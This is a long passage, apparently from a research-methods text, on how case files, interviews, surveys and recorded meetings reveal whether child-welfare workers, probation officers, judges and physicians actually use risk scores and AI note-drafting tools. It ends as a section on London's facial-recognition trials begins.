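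The notes contained many details that risk scores usually leave out. One mother was about to lose her job and was already looking for another. A parent was waiting to hear from a domestic violence service and a therapist. Grandparents objected to a father's court-ordered visits. Parents missed supervised visits with their son because they were looking for stable housing, which they thought the judge would also want. A tool that counted only missed visits would treat these absences as a lack of commitment.

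Notes also show how a family's situation changes, whereas a score describes it at one moment. For families with more than 40 contacts, Saxena and colleagues divided the notes into ten equal segments and tracked each topic across them. Discussion of risks rose as problems arose and fell as staff dealt with them. But a topic model can't show whether a housing problem was a reason for a decision or just came up that day. It can help researchers find the files worth reading, but coders still need to read them.

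More detailed notes are not necessarily better at predicting what happens to a family. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict whether children would return to their parents. The best model that used only risk assessment scores was right in 86.4% of cases, but it identified only 16.7% of the children who did not go home. The best model that used only topics from the notes identified 35.7% of them, and random guessing in proportion to the usual outcomes would identify about 20%. The comparison is rough because 277 families had usable notes but only 145 had the risk scores. Most children in the data also went home, so the 16.7% and 35.7% figures may each depend on a handful of families.

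### From assessed needs to probation plans

Case files are particularly useful when an assessment is supposed to lead to a plan and the plan to services, because reviewers can check whether each step led to the next. In the Canadian province of Manitoba, probation officers assess everyone who starts supervision to estimate their risk of reoffending and identify needs linked to crime, such as drug use or friends who break the law. Officers then have to write an intervention plan based on the results.

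In *Case Management in Manitoba Probation*, Bonta, Rugge and colleagues (2004) tested whether probation officers addressed the needs identified in assessments, both in their plans and in their meetings with clients. The researchers collected the assessments, plans and files, and asked officers to record meetings soon after the plan was complete, three months later and six months later. Coders worked through the recordings in five-minute segments and noted whether anyone talked about each identified need.

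Officers based their plans more on what the court had ordered than on what the assessment had found, and they addressed clients' needs in meetings less often than the researchers expected. *Exploring the Black Box of Community Supervision* (Bonta, Rugge and colleagues, 2008), a later paper evidently from the same project, again reports that officers often did not follow the principles behind the assessment. Public Safety Canada's *From Case Management to Change Agent* (2012) gives more detail on that research, which covered 62 officers and 154 clients. How often officers met a client depended only slightly on the client's risk level, and officers rarely worked directly on important needs such as attitudes that favour crime.

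A plan can match an assessment even if the officer ignored the assessment. Suppose an assessment identifies alcohol, unemployment and criminal friends as a man's main needs, and the court has already ordered alcohol treatment. The officer copies the court's order into the plan and adds nothing else. A reviewer who compares only the assessment and the plan will find that one need in three matches, although the assessment contributed nothing. The coding form should therefore have a separate column for court orders. The best test of whether officers used the assessment is whether their plans address needs that it identified and the court did not mention.

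An officer may also have good reasons to leave a need out of a plan. He can't cancel a court order, and a client who already has to attend two programmes may have no time for a third. Officers in Winnipeg who supervised adults had an average of 99 clients each. Workload was also the most common reason officers gave for not taking part in the study, and only 62 of the 108 supervising officers submitted any cases. If the busiest officers didn't take part, assessments probably had even less effect across the province than the study found.

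### Silence and citation

The reasons in a case file, like the override reasons in a log, are usually written after the decision by staff who know who may read them. Moon and colleagues report that caseworkers at the Midwestern agency used both their notes and the risk scores as evidence to justify their recommendations to the district attorney and the judge. Notes written for that purpose will tend to contain whatever supports the recommendation.

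Saxena and colleagues found several cases in which caseworkers gave parents tasks so that they could document their response to a risk. The researchers also warn that inexperienced caseworkers may leave their own mistakes out of the case file. One case manager did not feel comfortable supervising joint visits by parents with a history of domestic violence, and used an incomplete assessment as grounds for refusing the visits. The researchers learned of this only because the case manager's colleague on another team had written it down.

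A decision-maker may have used a score even if the file never mentions it. A screener who sees a score of 3 may stop worrying about a report, close it and write only that the allegation was vague. The score changed her decision, but a coder would find it neither mentioned in the file nor given as a reason.

Citing a score in a case file does not show that it affected the decision. A screener may decide to investigate because of a police report and then add that the score was 18, since a number is easy to defend. If agency policy requires staff to mention the score, every file may cite it. This would be ceremonial compliance, in which staff complete the required steps with a tool but decide as they did before.

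Researchers can look for selective citation by comparing how often staff cite scores that support their decision with how often they cite scores that don't. Suppose staff investigate 100 reports with high scores and 100 with low ones, and cite the score in 60 of the high-scoring files and five of the low-scoring ones. Staff who routinely weighed the score would presumably have explained more often why they acted despite a low one, so the gap suggests that they mention the score mainly when it supports their decision. The score may still have influenced them, because a high score may have changed the decision in some of the 60 files. Notes automatically time-stamped before the score appeared are better evidence, because they show what the screener thought without it.

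### Records compared with observed visits

Researchers who watched medical visits and then read the records have found that even simple factual entries can be wrong. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) studied 180 visits to two American emergency departments. Observers followed nine physicians in specialist training, made audio recordings and ticked off each part of the physical examination on a checklist. The observers and the people who extracted data from the records did not know each other's findings.

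The researchers checked two parts of each record. For the review of systems, in which a physician asks about symptoms in up to 14 parts of the body, such as the heart or the skin, recordings confirmed 755 of 1,961 documented systems (38.5%). For the physical examination, observers confirmed 760 of 1,429 documented systems (53.2%). The researchers counted only entries that an observer could have verified by watching, such as "lungs clear to auscultation", which implies that the physician used a stethoscope.

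Much of the gap in the review of systems came from a standard sentence stating that all other systems were negative. Physicians had entered it in 97 of 177 records, and the researchers counted it as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. When the researchers ignored that sentence, the recordings confirmed 54.2% of the remaining entries. This is still low, especially since the researchers resolved doubtful cases in the physicians' favor when assigning symptoms to systems.

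The errors were much less common in examinations relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of those areas, compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat. Physicians had apparently examined the relevant areas and documented other examinations without doing them. American rules had linked payment to documentation since the 1990s, which gave physicians a reason to record more than they had done.

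Some of the unconfirmed examinations may have taken place out of the observers' sight. The observers followed only the trainees, but senior physicians also signed the notes and could edit them. The researchers had told the trainees that the study was about how physicians spend their time. When the trainees learned its real purpose, three of the original 12 withdrew their data, and nobody can tell whether those three kept better or worse records than the rest.

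If child protection staff behave similarly, a required line such as "risk score reviewed" is about as trustworthy as the ear examination recorded for a patient with stomach pain. A sentence explaining why a high score did not fit this family is more credible, because the caseworker had to think about the case to write it.

Records also leave things out. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024) compared notes with recordings of 49 visits to 11 clinicians in the US health service for veterans. Thirty-one notes accurately reflected the issues patients had raised, but only 21 accurately reflected those clinicians had raised. Most notes omitted something, and only 26 contained a plan for every issue they listed. For studies of tools, the most important omissions are likely to be acts that don't change the record, such as looking at a score and dismissing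 it, considering an option and rejecting it, or talking a case over with a colleague.

To find such omissions, researchers need another source of information about what happened. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, sent trained actors to primary care practices in New Jersey to check both the care and the records. Because the actors present a prepared case, researchers know in advance what the physician should have been able to learn. In poorer countries, clinics may have no usable records to check. Aujla, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, reviewed the alternatives for such clinics and found no method clearly better than the others.

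### Templates and AI-drafted notes

Templates make it harder to tell whether the person who signed a file wrote the words in it. If an agency's software inserts the risk score into every screening note, the score will be there whether or not anyone looked at it. A template can also supply the reason for a decision. When staff choose "score considered with other information" from a menu, identical wording in 500 files shows only that they selected the same option. Coders should therefore get a blank copy of each template and count only what staff added or changed.

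Language models make case files harder to review because they can write a different note for every case. A coder can recognise a stock sentence that recurs across files, but a generated paragraph about one patient looks like the physician's own reasoning. Many hospitals now use AI scribes, such as the note-drafting tool at Stanford. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* (2025) describes a study of dermatologists whose notes grew by 30 to 50 words with such a tool, while the part they contributed themselves fell by nearly half. A reviewer who took length as a sign of careful thought would misjudge these notes.

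Only one of the six papers in that review explicitly tested whether the notes were accurate. It gave them an average accuracy score of 48 out of 50 but also reported a "few" invented statements in a sample of 35 notes, without saying how many. A note can be free of errors and still omit something important, so *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) scores accuracy and completeness separately.

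An AI scribe may record some things more fully than a tired physician would, such as a symptom the patient mentioned in passing. But it works from what people say aloud, so if a physician silently reads a risk score and decides to ignore it, the draft won't mention this unless she adds it. If the software can also read the patient's record, it could insert the score into a note by a physician who never saw it.

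Reviewers can recover some of the lost evidence if the hospital or agency saves the AI's draft alongside the signed version. A physician who deleted or rewrote a sentence must have read at least that part, but one who left the draft unchanged may have approved it or never read it. If the recording also survives, researchers can compare the note with the conversation, which Berdahl's team could do only by sending observers into the room.

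## Interviews and surveys

A screener who reads a score and decides to ignore it may leave no trace of that decision in the log or the case file, so researchers usually have to ask her why. Interviews can also explain figures that records alone do not, as the Polish interviews did for the clerks who almost never changed a profile. But interviews show only what people say they did, and even honest people can be wrong about their own behaviour.

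### General questions, recent cases and desk-side interviews

The simplest method is to ask general questions, such as "How often do you look at the score?" or "When do you find it useful?" These work well for learning about rules, opinions and office politics, but less well for measuring use, because the screener has to sum up hundreds of reports in her head. She may describe the agency's policy, the few cases she remembers best, or how carefully she would like to work.

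A researcher can instead walk through a recent case with her, asking what the caller said, which page she opened first, what she was planning to do before the score appeared, and what she did next. The researcher should choose the case from the log, since people asked for an example tend to offer a striking one, such as the time the tool was badly wrong. Two overrides and two agreements from the past week would give a fairer picture. As in a case-file review, the researcher should also hide what happened to the family later.

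Questions about a particular case yield better evidence than questions about habits, partly because the screener can recall a sequence of events instead of estimating an average. Her answers are also easier to check. If she says she read the family's history before the score for Tuesday's report, the log may show which page she opened first, whereas no single record can disprove a claim that she usually does so.

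The third method, the desk-side interview or contextual inquiry, relies much less on the worker's memory because the researcher sits beside her and asks her to think aloud while she uses the tool. It takes far more time per decision, and the agency has to let outsiders watch confidential work.

Researchers can also check their conclusions with the staff. Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, conducted 26 interviews at two county agencies, watched staff use the tool seven times, and then discussed their initial findings in eleven focus groups. Staff said that supervisors opened the tool's output during a team meeting, compared it with the report and the family's history, and reached a group decision that might differ from the output. Supervisors in particular valued the tool as extra information. Gibbs, Loper and colleagues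 (2024), in *Implementing Algorithmic Decision-Making Tools in Child Welfare Systems*, also list staff role among the influences on how useful people found such tools, so a study that interviews only supervisors may exaggerate an office's enthusiasm. Focus groups can correct a researcher's misunderstanding of the job, but they are less likely to correct a flattering account that the whole office shares.

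### How Allegheny's staff decide when to rely on the score

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at Allegheny County's hotline office. They sat beside all the screeners and two of the supervisors, then interviewed everyone separately for about 47 minutes each. Observing decisions this way is slow. The screeners took 32 calls while the researchers watched, but only seven led to a recommendation that used the tool. The two supervisors made 14 decisions with it in an hour and a half.

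Staff relied less on the score when they had information that it did not reflect. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the data included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode it. In another, the score was low, but staff investigated because the caller had described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. Staff also discounted high scores that they attributed to separated parents repeatedly reporting each other.

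These decisions depend on what staff believe about the tool. The county told them little about the model, to discourage them from adjusting the data they entered to get the score they wanted. Staff tried to work out how the model behaved by guessing scores before they appeared, or by running the tool with and without a particular family member. Many of their beliefs were roughly right. For example, they thought that adding people to a report raised the score. This was true of parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowered it.

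Other beliefs were wrong. A supervisor thought that receiving public assistance raised a family's score, but the model had not used welfare records since November 2018. One screener said that the allegations made no difference, then reran the tool with new allegations and saw the score rise. Such mistakes affect how researchers should interpret an override. For example, a screener might sincerely explain that she discounted a high score to correct for welfare records, but that would be a poor reason because the tool no longer uses them.

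Interviewees also described pressure to agree with the tool. A supervisor who wants to close a report with a score of 18 or more must go through an override process and explain the decision in writing. Staff knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss these overrides, and some believed there was an unspoken limit on how many were allowed. Several said they sometimes followed the score against their own judgement. As with the Polish clerks, the database records these decisions as ordinary agreement. Staff took a risk in admitting this in such a small office, and Kawakami and colleagues left even the participants' code numbers off some sensitive quotations.

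The score seems to have mattered most when staff were undecided. All four supervisors and some of the screeners said it helped them in uncertain cases, and one screener followed it more when in a hurry. But they generally disregarded scores in the middle of the range, between about 10 and 14, because they could not tell what those scores meant. The average effect across all scores could therefore be small even if a score of 17 often settled a doubtful case.

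### Explaining a smaller racial gap

Interviews are especially useful when researchers have already found a pattern in the records. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues combined interviews with an analysis of records in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children was 20% for Allegheny's algorithm alone and 9% for the workers' decisions.

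The figure for the algorithm alone describes a hypothetical office in which the score decides every report. To produce it, researchers choose a cut-off and treat every past report that scored at or above it as screened in. They then calculate the screen-in rate for each group and compare the gap between groups with the gap in the workers' real decisions on the same reports.

The choice of cut-off can change the result. Suppose a cut-off of 10 would screen in 70 of 100 Black children and 50 of 100 white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. With the same scores, a cut-off of 18 might screen in 30 Black children and 18 white children, a gap of 12 points. The fairest comparison uses a cut-off that screens in as many children overall as the workers did. Otherwise, part of the difference between the workers and the hypothetical office may arise because the office investigates more or fewer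 families.

The records show that the workers' decisions had a smaller gap, but not how the workers produced it. Lee and colleagues use the interviews to explain it as the result of holistic judgement, meaning that workers considered a family's whole situation and did not simply apply the score. Accounts that Kawakami and colleagues collected in the same office make this explanation plausible. Some staff thought that the tool gave higher scores to families from disadvantaged racial and economic groups, and many discounted scores that they attributed to a long history with public services. If Black families tended to have longer histories of this kind, discounting those scores would narrow the gap even if the workers never thought about race.

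This explanation fits the figures, but others might too. Researchers could test it by checking whether workers departed from the score most often in the kinds of cases they described. The comparison also does not show whether the tool made the workers' own decisions more or less equal, because it includes no decisions made without a score.

### Judges who cite scores selectively

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) reports interviews with 27 judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial in four large US criminal courts. They made up 44% of the 61 judges who did this work there. Esthappan mainly asked general questions, such as when judges found risk scores more or less useful. The interviews took place by video call and lasted 52 minutes on average.

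The judges described competing pressures. They often had about five minutes to decide, and might receive the papers only as the case was called. One judge said that when he was in a hurry, he turned straight to the score. The law required them to protect the public, but with the least restrictive conditions that would do so. They also worried about appearing in the news if someone they released hurt another person, and in two of the counties they had to stand for re-election.

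Judges cited the score when it helped them with one of these pressures and set it aside when it did not. One judge routinely dismissed scores she thought were too high, such as that of a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack cocaine, whose score reflected a long criminal record. She also dismissed low scores when the defendant had a dangerous weapon. Another judge admitted that he sometimes used a score to justify a decision that a victim opposed.

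Esthappan concludes that judges used the scores to legitimize punitive decisions. The interviews show more clearly that judges used the scores selectively than that they used them to be punitive. The judge with the unhappy victim cited the score in favour of a more lenient bond, and the judge in the crack cocaine example rejected a high score. Judges did say they feared criticism for releasing people far more than for detaining them. That fear could make them harsher overall, but interviews cannot show how often it did. Esthappan acknowledges that the study does not systematically measure effects on release, and suggests that transcripts of real hearings would be a better source.

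Fifty hours of observation in one of the courts provided a partial check. Several months after her interview, the judge who was concerned about weapons ordered the detention of a man with a low score. He faced a battery charge involving a high-capacity ammunition magazine, and she gave the same reason she had given in the interview. At the start of most hearings, the judge stated that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. Judges said this before they had decided anything, so it is not evidence that they used the score in a particular case.

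### Choosing whether to open a tool

Judges in these courts hear the score as part of the proceedings, but many other professionals can decide whether to consult a tool at all. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, call this choice adoption, define it as voluntary and consistent use, and distinguish it from reliance on the tool's output. Between October 2023 and October 2024, they and their colleagues conducted 16 interviews with people from medicine, law, journalism, and public health and welfare.

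They identified four influences on adoption: the person's professional background, their view of the tool, the consequences they might face, and the effects they expected on others. A doctor might avoid a tool because she trusts her own experience, doubts its accuracy, could be sued over its mistakes, or thinks it would be bad for her patient. A manager who treated all these reasons as a lack of trust might offer more evidence of accuracy, which would not address the risk of a lawsuit.

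People were also more willing to use a tool when they could easily see its mistakes. A public health worker explained that she can tell when a spreadsheet formula is wrong because it does not work when she enters it. A defence lawyer found mistakes harder to see in scores for the risk of reoffending, because he could not cross-examine a score as he could an expert witness. Many of the tools in this study generate text or search documents, so its findings apply only partly to risk scores.

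The evidence for the comparisons between professions is weaker than the evidence for the list of influences. Yu and Talwalkar report that people in journalism, medicine and public health used AI to adapt messages for different audiences. This use did not come up in the legal interviews, but there were only two of those, and one was with someone whose main expertise was research. Participants also needed experience with AI in their field, so the study probably missed people who had never considered using it.

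### What Virginia's judges said and did

Surveys collect many more answers than interviews, but in much less detail. In Virginia, a form called the Nonviolent Risk Assessment identifies drug and property offenders at low risk of reoffending. It recommends an alternative to the sentence in the state's guidelines, such as probation, treatment or jail instead of prison, but judges may ignore the recommendation.

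For *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) posted an anonymous survey to all 161 of the state's circuit court judges between November 2017 and January 2018, and 85 replied.

| Judges' answers | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Sentences for these offences should take future risk into account | 8 in 10 |
| Familiar or very familiar with the tool | 8 in 10 |
| Always or almost always consider its result | Half |
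| Usually consider its result | One third |
| Rely equally on the tool and on judicial experience | Half |
| Rely mainly on judicial experience | One third |
| Local alternatives to prison are less than adequate | 7 in 10 |

A response rate of 53% is high for a survey of judges, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty. If about 43 of the 85 who replied always or almost always consider the tool, the share among all 161 judges could be anywhere from 27%, if none of the others do, to 74%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely. But even the judge who wrote that he paid little attention to the forms cared enough to reply, and judges with no interest in the tool may have thrown the survey away.

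Garrett and Monahan also examined sentencing records from the 2016 fiscal year. Judges gave alternative sentences to 42% of the 3,396 offenders whom the tool rated as low risk and to 23% of the 4,020 whom it rated as higher risk. For low-risk offenders, the rate ranged from 7% to 85% among individual judges. Differences in their cases explain part of that range, but it is wide enough to show that an answer such as "I usually consider it" is weak evidence of how a judge sentences.

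The judges may have answered truthfully despite these figures, since someone can consider a recommendation in every case and reject most of them. The most useful check would be to compare each judge's answers with the sentences that judge imposed, but researchers can't do this because the survey was anonymous. Anonymity probably did make the replies franker.

The records did support one of the judges' explanations. Three quarters of the judges said that more treatment programmes and other alternatives would change their sentencing. In a related analysis, Garrett and Monahan found that judges imposed alternatives without jail more often in districts with more mental health and drug treatment. Those districts may differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that many judges disregarded the tool's recommendation because too few alternatives were available.

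### Surveys of ceremonial compliance

"Do you use the tool?" is a bad survey question because "use" can mean either completing a form or letting the result affect a decision. Suppose 95 of 100 probation officers complete a risk assessment for every client, but only 50 consider the result when they write the client's plan. Almost all of them could truthfully answer yes. Miller and Maloney (2013) surveyed community corrections staff, who supervise people on probation and parole, to study ceremonial compliance, in which staff complete a tool but don't use the result in their decisions.

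To detect ceremonial compliance, a survey needs separate questions on whether officers complete the assessment, read the result, and have recently changed a plan because of it. Officers who complete the form but answer no to the last question may be treating it as a formality, or they may have had no reason to change a plan, so the survey should also ask how often the result differed from what they expected. Officers could get into trouble for admitting that the form is a formality, so the share who admit it is more likely to be too low than too high.

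Conversely, people sometimes follow a tool they do not believe. Esthappan cites a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues (2019) in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, while 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. At least 16% of the judges therefore reported usually deciding in line with a tool without usually agreeing with it. The pressure that Allegheny's staff described is one possible reason. A survey limited to questions about trust would have underestimated how often these judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendations.

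### Can people report what influenced them?

All of these studies assume that people know at least partly why they decided as they did. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) challenged that assumption in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. When asked why, nobody mentioned its position, and almost everyone who was asked directly whether it had mattered said no.

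In another experiment, people who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They gave other reasons for their answer, such as Tide being well known. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this position infer a plausible cause for their choice, much as a stranger would, rather than observing the actual cause. In support, they found that outsiders who only read about a situation often gave the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

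If they are right, a judge who says she based her decision on a defendant's criminal record may be giving the reason judges are supposed to have. A high score might have made the record look worse to her without her noticing. The same problem applies to staff who say a score did affect them, because an outsider could also come up with "the score was high" as a plausible reason.

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report accurately on what they are paying attention to if they do so during the task or soon afterwards. Reports become less reliable when people have to generalise or explain causes. This is largely compatible with Nisbett and Wilson, who accepted that people know what they are attending to. The shoppers were not thinking about the order of the stockings, so they could not report on it. A screener who pauses over a score of 17 can report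 having done so, though she may still misjudge how much the score influenced her.

One screener in Allegheny told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never caused a change in recommendation. During the desk-side observation, the same screener planned to close a report, saw a high score, and recommended an investigation instead. The score was below the level that requires an investigation, but the screener explained, "I have to recommend it". The general claim was wrong, at least from then on, while the explanation given at the desk matched what the researchers had just seen. One incident cannot show how often such claims are wrong, but it is a reason not to take "never" literally, even from someone who can explain an individual decision clearly.

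When a screener says "I only glance at the score," she is describing how she reads it and implying that it has little effect on her. She may be right that she looks for only a second, and a log might support her, but the score could still affect her judgment. A score from 1 to 20 can be read at a glance, and a 19 can change how she interprets everything she reads afterwards.

Screeners may understate or overstate how much a score affects their decisions. A screener who is proud of her judgement has a reason to play the score down, while one who thinks managers are counting overrides has a reason to exaggerate how seriously she takes it. An interviewer would learn more by asking a screener to go through the last report she handled that had a high score, and could check her answers against any notes she wrote before the score appeared.

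## Direct observation and recorded meetings

An observer in the room can see what happens when a score appears, without relying on participants' memories or notes. She can follow the order of events, hear what people say to each other, and notice workarounds that nobody would enter in a database, such as a police officer setting off to stop a man while his colleagues are still studying the photograph. Some researchers take notes as they watch, while others record the event and analyse it afterwards, which takes longer but lets several people examine the same conversation.

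### Douglas County's screening meetings

Soon after Douglas County introduced its Decision Aide, it agreed to videotape its screening meetings for research. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses what the teams said. The county recorded 52 meetings, but 11 recordings did not save properly. Research assistants transcribed the other 41, which covered 207 referrals. The county was running a randomised trial at the time, so only some of these referrals went to teams that could see the score.

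In each discussion, the team first looked up the family's "priors", meaning the parents' earlier contact with the criminal justice system and the children's earlier contact with child protection. It then read the new report, deliberated and reached an initial decision. Teams with access to the score then opened it and made their final decision. Teams spent about 12 minutes on a referral on average, including three minutes on the priors, four and a half on the report and just under three on the deliberation. That left less than two minutes for everything else, including the score.

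Because of this order, one recording can hold the team's first decision, its reaction to the score and its final decision.

A transcript is more useful the more of the speech it keeps. When one undecided team opened the score and saw an 8, a caseworker's reaction ended with "It's like, eh?" A transcriber who tidied this into a full sentence would have removed the best evidence of what the score meant to the team. Transcribers also need to know who is speaking. The assistants in this study told people apart by details such as clothing, so they could follow a speaker through one meeting but not into the next. If the same objection comes up in ten meetings, the transcripts cannot show whether it came from ten people or one.

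Assistants coded the time spent on each stage, and senior researchers settled any discrepancies. Eiermann and colleagues analysed the content using open coding, grouping remarks into themes as they read instead of starting with a fixed list. They did this twice, independently, and wrote memos to resolve disagreements. Open coding suits a subject that few people have studied, but the themes depend more on the researchers' judgement than answers to set questions do.

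### Agreement, middling scores and disagreement

When the score matched the team's decision, caseworkers acknowledged it and went on to the next referral. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question such a score, though the tool's faults could affect it too. Caseworkers suspected, for example, that the tool gave too much weight to parents' drinking. If so, it also inflated the scores of families the team had already decided to investigate.

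Caseworkers had to choose between investigating a report and closing it, so they found scores in the middle of the range unhelpful. One called them "useless", and another said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." The screen did display the predicted rate of removal from home for every score. At the time, children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, and those who scored 20 had a 35% chance. In the transcripts, the teams discussed the score but never these percentages. Allegheny County's staff told interviewers that they, too, disregarded middling scores, so the pattern does not depend on one office or one research method.

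Teams talked most about scores that surprised them. Some made a game of guessing the score. In one exchange a caseworker guessed 8, learned that the score was 15, asked about the family's history and decided to "stick with 8". Teams usually attributed such differences to a weakness in the tool. They thought that it gave too much weight to a family's past or to particular facts such as alcohol use, or that it lacked context they had. In a case of suspected neglect with a score of 19, a caseworker argued that the child had food and soap and had made it home from school, and the team closed the report.

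Some of these explanations were sound. The tool does leave out the current allegation, as caseworkers were told in their three-hour training, so a low score is no reason to dismiss a new injury. But caseworkers also mistakenly expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score. The model did not use criminal records, but the mistake was easy to make because the team had read the parents' court records a few minutes earlier. An observer who knows which inputs a model uses can check spoken reasons against them and tell a justified objection from a misunderstanding.

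### A coefficient of −0.02

Eiermann and colleagues reasoned that if teams explain away unwelcome scores, their decisions should show no clear relation to the scores. They tested this with a logit regression, which estimates how the odds that a team screens in a report change with each extra point. The coefficient was −0.02 (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72), which they took as confirmation that the scores changed decisions only in isolated cases.

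The p-value means that if there were no relation, chance would produce a coefficient at least this far from zero about 72% of the time. It is not the probability that there is no relation. The standard error is more useful here because it shows which relations the data can rule out. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The last row of the table assumes that teams screen in 40% of the reports with a score of 1.

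| | Lower limit | Estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Each extra point multiplies the odds by | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Going from 1 to 20 multiplies the odds by | 0.15 | 0.68 | 3.0 |
| Share screened in at a score of 20 | 9% | 31% | 67% |

These figures are approximate because the published ones are rounded, but the range is very wide. The data are compatible with teams investigating far more of the highest-scoring families than the lowest-scoring ones, or far fewer, and rule out only a steeper relation. The paper does not give the number of referrals in the regression, which may be well below 207. In the model, every extra point also has the same effect on the odds. If teams ignore middling scores and respond only to extreme ones, as the transcripts suggest, a single slope could understate the response at the top of the scale.

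Even a precise estimate of the association between scores and decisions would not measure the score's influence. Decisions can follow the scores simply because both reflect a family's history, and a score can change decisions without producing any association. Suppose that before seeing the score, teams would screen in 50% of low-scoring reports but only 40% of high-scoring ones, because many high-scoring families already have an open case. If seeing a high score leads teams to screen in another 10% of the high-scoring reports, both rates become 50%. The regression would then show no association, although the score changed one in ten decisions about high-scoring reports. Open cases can affect decisions in this way because Colorado's rules let staff deal with a new concern within an existing assessment, and teams in the recordings closed four reports because social workers or a counsellor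 were already involved. To measure influence, researchers need to compare teams that saw the score with teams that did not, which the surrounding randomised trial made possible.

### Two changed decisions

The recordings provide more direct evidence than the regression, because researchers can hear whether a team changed its mind after opening the score. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases where this happened. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important information. After the team saw a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to take the uncertainty about the child's cuts more seriously. In the other, the team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker was no longer comfortable with that decision. The team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral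 and proposed a joint investigation.

If about 100 of the referrals went to teams with a score, the two changes amount to a rate of 2%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from well under 1% to about 7%. A rate at the upper end would matter to a county that screens thousands of reports a year. Both changes led to more investigation. In a third discussion, caseworkers had decided to close a report but worried that a supervisor would overturn the decision "because of the score", so a score could also affect a case at a later stage.

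The count leaves out any influence the tool had before the score appeared. A team that guesses scores for fun has some idea of what the tool will produce, and might decide to investigate a family because it expects a score of 19. In the laboratory, people who repeatedly saw an algorithm's output began to imitate it in their first answers. The count also leaves out cases where the score reassures someone. A doubtful caseworker who would have asked for another look at the file may decide not to when a low score supports the majority, and the recording then contains only a short remark that the score makes sense.

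### Probation meetings on tape

Researchers who already know what they are looking for can use a fixed coding list, as Bonta and colleagues did with their recordings of probation meetings in Manitoba. The coders marked a need, such as housing or drug use, as present only if they heard at least two statements about it. To test the coding, two research assistants independently coded 108 items on 25 tapes. Their median kappa was an excellent 0.94, but the lowest was 0.48, so some items were much harder to code consistently than others.

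The study also allows a rough comparison between what officers wrote in their plans and what they said. The table covers adults whose assessment identified the need.

| Need | Plan included a step to address it | Discussed in the first recorded meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Substance abuse | 80% | 78% (25 of 32) |
| Emotional problems | 71% | 65% (11 of 17) |
| Family or marriage | 29% | 90% (36 of 40) |
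| Housing | 17% | 57% (12 of 21) |
| Employment | 10% | 57% (16 of 28) |
| Friends who break the law | Rarely | 21% (8 of 38) |
| Attitudes that favour crime | Rarely | 9% (3 of 34) |

On the tapes, officers discussed employment problems with more than half of the clients who had them, but a researcher who read only the plans would conclude that officers ignored almost everyone's. The two columns cover different groups of clients, because the figures for plans include clients whose officers did not take part in the recordings. Even so, the gaps for family and employment are too large to dismiss.

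In Bonta and colleagues' study, about 39% of identified needs had a matching step in a plan. In the first recorded meetings, officers discussed 120 of the 243 needs identified among adults (49%) and 90 of the 149 identified among young people (60%). These figures suggest that the meetings covered more of the assessment than the plans did, although Bonta and colleagues conclude that much of it never reached the plans and that the meetings dealt with even less. The more serious problem is that officers seldom raised attitudes or criminal friends with adults, though both are among the strongest predictors of reoffending.

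The first meetings lasted under 23 minutes on average, and two thirds of officers covered about five needs in a session, which left roughly four minutes to discuss each one.

The high rates do not show that the assessment shaped the conversation, because an officer may ask every client about family, whether or not the form identifies a problem there. Researchers would also need to know how often officers discussed family with clients whose assessments identified no family problem. If that rate was also 90%, the assessment made no difference to whether officers discussed family. The low rates are easier to interpret, since whatever the officers' reasons, identifying a client's attitudes as a problem led to a discussion of those attitudes in only three of 34 first meetings.

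### From alert to stop in London

A single recording cannot capture a whole police operation, so Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, relied mainly on observation and conversation. The police were testing live facial recognition, in which software compares the faces of passers-by with pictures on a watchlist of people the police want to find. The software sends an alert when a face is similar enough to one of the pictures. Officers in a control room, often a van, compare the two pictures and decide whether colleagues on the street should stop the person.

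Fussey attended six of the ten trials, including the briefings and debriefings. He spent most of his time in the control room, where officers judged the alerts.

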